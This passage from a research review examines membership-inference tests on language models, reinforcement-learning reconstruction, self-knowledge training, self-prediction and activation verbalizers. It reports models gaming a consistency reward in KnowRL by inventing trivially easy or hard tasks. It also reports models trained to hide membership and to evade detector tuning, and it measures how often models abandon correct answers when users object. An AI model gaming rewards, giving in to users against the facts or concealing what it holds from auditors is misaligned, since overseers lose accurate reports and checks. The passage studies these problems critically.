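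Blind baselines support the simpler explanation. The word-counting baseline in *Leak It* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.970 on WikiMIA, higher than the soft prompt. However, it used whole texts, while the soft prompt was given only 128 tokens of each. *FiMMIA* (2025) trained simple classifiers on recent membership benchmarks, including a text benchmark from Fu's group that is probably WIKIMIA-24. It found severe differences between members and non-members in every benchmark except a set of captioned images.

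*OLMo-Detect* (2026) tested the soft prompt on a benchmark designed to remove such differences. The soft prompt's scores, averaged over model sizes, were between 0.04 and 0.10. These appear to be the shares of members found at a 5% false alarm rate, where guessing would give 0.05. The near-perfect results therefore seem to come mostly from the choice of texts.

A developer could also use this kind of training to hide membership. When Fu's team trained Llama 2 to make the losses of members and non-members more alike, the average AUROC of existing tests fell from 0.626 to 0.570, and the model kept almost all of its general knowledge. In another experiment, they trained models to avoid giving a valid answer after someone had tuned them as detectors. Detection was then worse than before the tuning. If a model doesn't answer "Yes", that is therefore only weak evidence that a text was absent from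 its training data.

### Rewarding a model for rebuilding texts

Active reconstruction, the method from Yin and colleagues that Dai's team used to study changes in the readout, does not tell the model which texts are members. It assumes that a model can relearn a text more easily if it has seen that text before. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model receives the opening of a candidate text, which is about half of an ordinary document, or a mathematics problem and the first quarter of its solution.
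2. It writes 32 continuations.
3. A program compares each continuation with the true ending and with seven endings from other candidates. The reward is the highest similarity to any of the eight.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the continuations with higher rewards more likely, and the process repeats.
5. The trained model writes 32 new continuations, and their similarity to the true ending becomes the membership score.

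Similarity depends on shared words, words in the same order, and shared phrases of at least three words. The seven wrong endings keep the reward from simply teaching the model the true ending. If the model has seen the text, its continuations should still move towards it.

In the stronger version of the method, the reward also depends on the estimated probability p that the text is a member:

expected reward = p · (best match among all eight endings) + (1 − p) · (best match among the seven wrong ones)

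Suppose a continuation has a similarity of 0.6 to the true ending and at most 0.2 to any wrong one. If p is 0.8, the expected reward is at most 0.52. If p is 0.3, it is at most 0.32.

The table compares the stronger version with two simpler tests. One samples continuations without extra training, and the other subtracts a second model's loss on the same text.

| Texts | Members and non-members | Sampling only | Loss with comparison model | Reconstruction |
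|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Older or newer | 0.815 | not tested | 0.924 |
| BookMIA | Older or newer | 0.736 | not tested | 0.784 |
| WikiMIA-2024 Hard | Older or newer versions of articles | 0.543 | not tested | 0.606 |
| AIME problems | 2021 to 2024, or 2025 | 0.727 | 0.678 | 0.859 |
| Olympia Math | Random split | 0.595 | 0.703 | 0.705 |
| Aya instructions | Included in post-training or left out | 0.613 | 0.680 | 0.665 |
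| WildChat conversations | Included in post-training or left out | 0.569 | 0.662 | 0.656 |

The two highest scores come from sets in which members are older than non-members. On BookMIA, the blind baseline from Das and colleagues did better, with an AUROC of 0.914. When the groups don't differ by date, reconstruction only matches the loss test that uses a comparison model. Reconstruction is more practical because it doesn't need that second model, but these scores don't show that it finds information that is missing from the output. Both methods beat the probes that Dai's team trained on Aya and WildChat.

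Reconstruction got its best result on a fair split when the model had been trained on paraphrases. Yin's team trained Tülu 2 7B on reworded versions of the Olympia Math members, then tested it on the original wording. The basic version of reconstruction, which doesn't use the estimate p, reached 0.694, compared with 0.601 for the loss test with a comparison model. Because the split was random, dates can't explain the result, so the training may have brought out a memory of the content that was less clear from the losses. Each run had only 64 texts, though, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

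Another experiment produced an AUROC of about 0.98, but that score can also reflect writing style. The team trained Qwen2.5 7B on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and used Gemini's solutions to the same problems as non-members. A student model that has picked up DeepSeek's style will reconstruct DeepSeek's solutions more easily, even for problems it wasn't trained on. Testing it on new problems would show how much of the score comes from style.

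Reinforcement learning also seems to matter for the method. In a test on AIME, it raised the AUROC, while ordinary fine-tuning on the candidate texts lowered the AUROC as training continued, probably because fine-tuning taught the model members and non-members alike. Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning was revealing old exposure by applying the same procedure to a copy of Tülu 2 that had never seen the AIME members and checking whether that copy also rebuilt the older problems more easily.

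### Training a model to state its limits

A model could also learn to recognize the limits of its knowledge in general, without labels for individual texts. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B invent tasks that they considered feasible or infeasible for themselves. The model then judged each task eight times, and the reward measured agreement:

reward = number of judgments in the majority / 8

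If six of the eight judgments are "feasible", the reward is 0.75. The reward does not depend on whether the model can do the task, so a model that called everything feasible would get the maximum. People checked the 100 examples used to start the process, but not the tasks the models invented during training. The published settings list a temperature of 0 for the judgments. At that setting a model normally gives the same answer every time, so it is unclear how much disagreement there was to reduce.

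The models learned to exploit the reward by inventing very easy or very complicated tasks. In response, Kale and Dhami filtered out near-copies, awkward sentences and tasks with telltale words such as "video".

After 30 rounds, Llama's score for consistency between creating a task and later judging it rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, a gain of 9.4 percentage points (the reported 28% is relative to the starting score). The training improved more than self-consistency, because both models also did better on SelfAware, an outside test with answerable and unanswerable questions. Llama's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1 to 63.1, and Qwen's rose from 62.2 to 68.3.

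But what the models learned may not be specific to them. Llama labeled as infeasible the task of identifying the exact cause of the Permian–Triassic extinction with irrefutable evidence, which nobody can do. Qwen gave the same label to extracting social security numbers from customers' emails, which a model would decline to do for safety reasons. Kale and Dhami compared each trained model only with its untrained version, so another model's judgments might have described the trained model's limits just as well.

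### Is the self-description about the model?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did. Their predictions about capable AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35, so the models seem to be describing a typical AI assistant.

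The pair then fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. Each example showed several yes-or-no questions of one kind and the number of times out of 100 that the model would answer "Yes". To test the result, they chose a tendency that varies between models:

gap = how often the model affirms a behaviour when that means "Yes" − how often it affirms it when that means "No"

The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured gaps for 40 kinds of question left out of the training.

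| Model | Before training | After training, new behaviour | After training, old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

All four models got better at predicting their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour. Qwen's predictions matched its behaviour before training more closely than its behaviour afterwards. Llama's behaviour changed most, though its predictions fit the new behaviour better.

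Some of what each model learned was specific to that model. On a test of demographic bias, training raised the correlation for Gemma's self-reports by 0.41. But predictions based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 for Gemma, and the same calculation gives 0.07 to 0.14 for the other three. There was no consistent gain on tests of ability or of giving in to users.

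In another experiment, models learned to predict one feature of their next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 43.2%. But Llama barely improved at describing its general behaviour, with the average correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar's tentative explanation is that the activations for a prompt already contain information about the coming response, so fine-tuning only has to teach the model to put that information into words. They suggest that no single forward pass represents how a model tends to behave across many situations, so the model can only memorize a description of that behavior. They propose testing this explanation with a linear probe, but did not examine activations.

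If they are right, it should be easier to train a model to report familiarity with a name than to report a general tendency, because the familiarity signal appears when the model reads the name. Ferrara successfully trained small models to name injected states, which fits this idea. Such training has limits, though, as refusal tuning worked for questions about unfamiliar people but mostly failed for associated errors. Training a model to report whether a text was in its training data would also require a trace of that text in the activations, and most probes on fair splits have found a weak trace at best.

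### Having another model read the activations

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and uses a second model, called a verbalizer, to describe the first model's activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two versions of this approach. Patchscopes inserts the activation vector of one token into the verbalizer while the verbalizer processes a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the vectors for a whole text and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

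The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. For comparison, the team gave the same type of model the original text instead of the activations. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Access to the activations gave no overall advantage. The team also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then had another model answer from the reconstructed text. When the reconstruction used the vectors for all tokens, this method matched LIT on most kinds of fact. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

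Li and colleagues invented people and trained only the target model, the one under study, on their biographies, to separate its knowledge from the verbalizer's. When names and backgrounds matched as they often do in real life, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when the team shuffled the backgrounds, which suggests that the verbalizer had been guessing from the names. With made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned them.

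They also reversed the test, so that the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts and the target had not. A faithful verbalizer should then have scored zero, but LIT scored 12% to 45% and Patchscopes 24% to 50%, reporting facts the target had never learned. Lucky guesses may account for part of this, because the team's verbalizer training set had at most ten possible values per attribute and Patchscopes gets many attempts at each question. The experiments used fairly small models, so larger or newer verbalizers may do better.

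The same error could lead an investigator to conclude wrongly that a text was in a model's training data. Suppose a novel was in the verbalizer's training data but not in the model's. The investigator gives the model a passage from the novel and passes its activations to the verbalizer. The activations contain enough of the wording for the verbalizer to recognize the passage, so it may report that the text is familiar to the model when it is familiar only to the verbalizer.

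Passages that only one of the two models was trained on would expose the problem:

| Passage was in the training data of | Report based on the target's memory | Report based on the verbalizer's memory |
|---|---|---|
| The target only | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
| The verbalizer only | Unfamiliar | Familiar |

A copy of the target can serve as the verbalizer, so that both models have the same training data. The copy's report from the hidden states is then useful only if it is more accurate than the copy's output after reading the passage as ordinary text.

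### Comparison with a reader who sees only the text

A model trained to report membership should have to outperform a classifier that is trained on the same labeled examples but has access only to the texts. Das and colleagues trained their word-based classifier on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest, so that it could not succeed by memorizing its examples. The model's reports should also be tested on texts that were not among its labeled examples.

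The reader should also be about as capable as the reporter, so counting words shows only the minimum score possible without memory. A stronger reader would be a similar language model trained on neither group of texts, with its own soft prompt tuned on the same 160 examples. If it also scored 0.97 on WIKIMIA-24, the original result would not be evidence of memory.

This comparison is still necessary when members and non-members come from the same collection. On a benchmark that takes both from the Pile, *Leak It* found that checking dates was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.556, but counting words reached 0.646. *CheckMIABench* (2026) built a cleaner split of the Pile, on which two text-only classifiers scored 0.490 and 0.497. None of the membership tests it tried on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters did significantly better than 0.5. With 1,000 texts in each group,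 the standard error is about 0.013, so a trained reporter would need an AUROC of roughly 0.53 on this split to do significantly better than guessing.
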